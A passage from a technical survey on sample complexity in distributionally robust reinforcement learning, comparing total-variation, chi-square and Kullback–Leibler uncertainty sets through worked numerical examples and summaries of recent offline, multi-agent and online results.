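The chi-square bounds match when σ is at most about (1 − γ)² or at least about 1. For σ in between, they differ by a factor of at most about 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The same radius can give sets of different sizes under the two distances, so each column can be compared only with ordinary learning.

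Every sample count grows as 1/ε², with or without robustness. So for these two sets, robustness changes the constant but not the convergence rate. The constant depends on how far ahead the program has to plan and can become very large.

### Why total variation narrows the range of values

The learner estimates the average value of the next state from N samples, and its errors accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. How large they are depends on how much the value can change in one step. Let R be the range of V, meaning the gap between its highest and lowest values. One step's reward is at most 1, so a policy cannot keep making jumps of size R. Along a typical path the variance of the next value is of order R on average, not R². Shi and colleagues bound the accumulated error by a constant times

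√(R/((1 − γ)²N)).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, R can be as large as 100 at γ = 0.99. The error is then about 1,000/√N, so reaching an error of 1 takes about a million samples.

A total variation set makes R smaller. Whatever the current state, Q can move a probability of σ to the state with the lowest value. Hence every state satisfies

V(s) ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)V_max + γσV_min.

Applying this to the state with the highest value and subtracting V_min from both sides gives R ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5, the range R is below 2, the accumulated error is about 141/√N, and 20,000 samples are enough.

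The estimation error also passes through the worst case without amplification. For total variation, the dual formula for the lowest expected value is

max over α of { E_P[min(V, α)] − σ(α − V_min) }.

For given values V, only the average of min(V, α) depends on the transition probabilities. The learner also needs no data on the worst state, because the uncertainty set does not require absolute continuity.

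A small example from the lower-bound proof shows why the saving stops there. A device is either idle, with reward 0, or running, with reward 1. One of two buttons starts it with probability p, the other with probability p − Δ, and the learner does not know which button is which. In the worst case, both probabilities are lower by σ and a running device stops with probability σ. Pressing the wrong button loses about Δ·R, or Δ/σ, in reward each time. The total over the horizon is about Δ/(σ(1 − γ)), so a total loss of ε corresponds to a Δ of order σ(1 − γ)ε. Since p is of order σ, distinguishing the buttons takes about σ/Δ² samples, which is 1/((1 − γ)²σε²).

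*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) extends the method of estimating transitions and then solving the robust problem to policies scored by their long-run average reward. It obtains minimax-optimal sample sizes there too.

### Why chi-square amplifies rare transitions

For chi-square, the lowest expected value is

max over α of { E_P[min(V, α)] − √(σ · Var_P(min(V, α))) }.

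The square root is steepest when the variance is close to zero, which happens when a bad next state is rare. Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute the need for more samples to this nonlinear dependence on P, which turns a small error in the transition probabilities into a much larger error in the worst case.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing after that. If it breaks down with probability q at each step, its value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01 this is about 50, and an error of 0.001 in q changes it by about 2.5.

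In ordinary learning, q is the nominal probability itself. The learner estimates it from N samples with a standard error of about 0.1/√N, so the standard error of the value is about 249/√N. Reducing it to 1 takes about 62,000 samples.

Under chi-square with σ = 1, a nominal breakdown probability of about 0.0001 gives a worst-case probability of 0.01. The estimate of the nominal probability has a standard error 10 times smaller, but the worst case multiplies that error by 51. Estimating the value with a standard error of 1 now takes 1.6 million samples, about 26 times as many. At γ = 0.999, with a worst-case breakdown probability of 0.001, the ratio is about 250.

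When γ is close to 1, breakdowns with a probability of about 1 − γ matter most. Ordinary learning benefits from their small sampling error, but the worst case over a chi-square set amplifies that error enough to cancel the benefit, as it did for rare losses. The set also does not narrow the range of values, because Q can only use next states that are possible under P. A running machine is therefore still worth 50 more than a broken one.

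### Different targets

The 50-fold saving under total variation does not mean that a robust learner finds the ordinary best policy with less data. For example, a machine in its basic state can either work for a reward of 0.6 per step or spend one step, earning nothing, on an upgrade that raises the reward to 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, never upgrading is worth 60 and upgrading is worth 99, so the ordinary best policy is to upgrade.

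With a total variation radius of 0.5, in the worst case the upgrade fails half the time and an upgraded machine returns to the basic state with probability 0.5 at every step. Always upgrading then has a robust value of 49.5. Keeping on without upgrading still has a value of 60, because the machine is already in the worst state, so the robust learner keeps on. Even with unlimited data, the robust learner remains 39 below the best value in the nominal environment, and the ordinary learner remains 10.5 below the best robust value.

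The robust problem takes fewer samples partly because it involves less planning. When half of the probability can go to the worst state at every step, an advantage gained now mostly disappears within a few steps. The lower sample count doesn't help someone who expects the nominal environment. The set and radius should reflect the changes a user expects, since a low sample count may only mean that the set defines an easier problem.

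### Kullback–Leibler sets

Rare transitions matter even more for Kullback–Leibler sets, so the bounds depend on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds for every radius.

With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, robust learning needs about as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning when σ is below 0.0001. It needs about 270 times as many at σ = 1 and about 2,000 times as many at σ = 3, and at both values the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms. But once σ reaches log(1/p_min), about 4.6, robust learning needs only about 1/p_min, or 100, samples per state-action pair, whatever the target accuracy.

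The drop occurs because moving all probability to a next state with probability p under P takes a divergence of log(1/p). At a radius of 4.6, Q can make any possible next state certain. The learner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The resulting policy assumes the worst possible outcome at every step, which few users would want.

The bounds are much further apart when some transitions are very rare. With p_min at one in a million and σ = 1, the cost is between 10,000 and a million times the ordinary one. Just below σ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 100,000 times the ordinary cost, while the lower bound equals the ordinary cost. Wang and colleagues say the gap at any radius is at most the larger of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p_min, which would be 10,000 here, but their own bounds at this radius differ by more than that.

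These counts grow as 1/ε² only for a fixed p_min. If p_min can shrink as the sample grows, the two-point argument for rare losses applies to a single transition, and the slow rates return. The same holds for Cressie–Read sets with k below 2.

The exponent of 1/ε can also change if the uncertainty set applies to the total cost of a run rather than to each transition. For such Cressie–Read sets, Chávez and Li's upper bound grows as 1/ε³ at k = 3 and as 1/ε⁶ at k = 3/2, though some of the extra powers may be unnecessary.

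### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner often has only records of past decisions. Shi and colleagues show that if those records include every state-action pair, their sample counts still hold with SA replaced by 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the rarest pair's share of the records. With 200 equally common pairs, the counts do not change. If the rarest of the 200 pairs makes up one record in 20,000, the learner needs 100 times as many samples. Ordinary learning also needs more samples when coverage is poor, so robustness does not cause this increase.

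*Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to two opposing players and runs of H steps. In its lower-bound construction, the difference a learner must detect is of order ε/H² when the radius σ is below about 1/H, and of order σε/H above that. The two-button example follows the same pattern, with 1 − γ in place of 1/H, which suggests that a larger radius again reduces the number of samples needed.

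*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers transition distributions that are mixtures of d known ones. For Kullback–Leibler sets, its bound on the gap to the best robust value falls as 1/√K with K recorded runs. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and without limit as the radius goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' result for small radii suggests that the growth at small radii comes from the proof, although their result assumes a simulator.

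### Learning by interaction

Without a simulator or past records, the learner must act in the nominal environment and sees only the states that its own actions lead to. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) both measure cumulative robust regret, the gap between the best robust value and that of the policy in use, summed over K runs. If the regret grows as √K, the average gap falls as 1/√K, but if it grows in proportion to K, the average gap does not shrink.

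Robust learning with a total variation set takes relatively few samples with a simulator, but it can be impossible through online interaction. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that for some total variation problems every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to K. The set can include a Q that leads to states the nominal environment never reaches. A simulator can supply samples from those states, but a learner that interacts with the nominal environment never visits them, so it cannot learn how to act there.

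The same paper shows that learning by interaction can require many samples even when the nominal environment reaches every relevant state. With several learners and a long enough horizon, the lower bound depends on the number of joint actions. Ten learners with five actions each have 50 individual actions but about 9.8 million joint ones. For ordinary games with a simulator, Chen, Chi and colleagues describe a method whose sample requirement grows only with the number of individual actions. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) treats chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets in the interactive robust setting, but for Kullback–Leibler sets it assumes a bound on the optimal value of the dual variable.

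A regret of order √K over K runs is possible if the worst-case environment does not visit any state much more often than the nominal one does. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves a bound proportional to √(C·K), where C limits this ratio of visits. The number of runs needed for an average gap of ε then still grows as 1/ε², but is also proportional to C. If a dangerous state is 100 times as common in the worst case as in training, the bound implies about 100 times as many runs, because the learner rarely visits that state in training.
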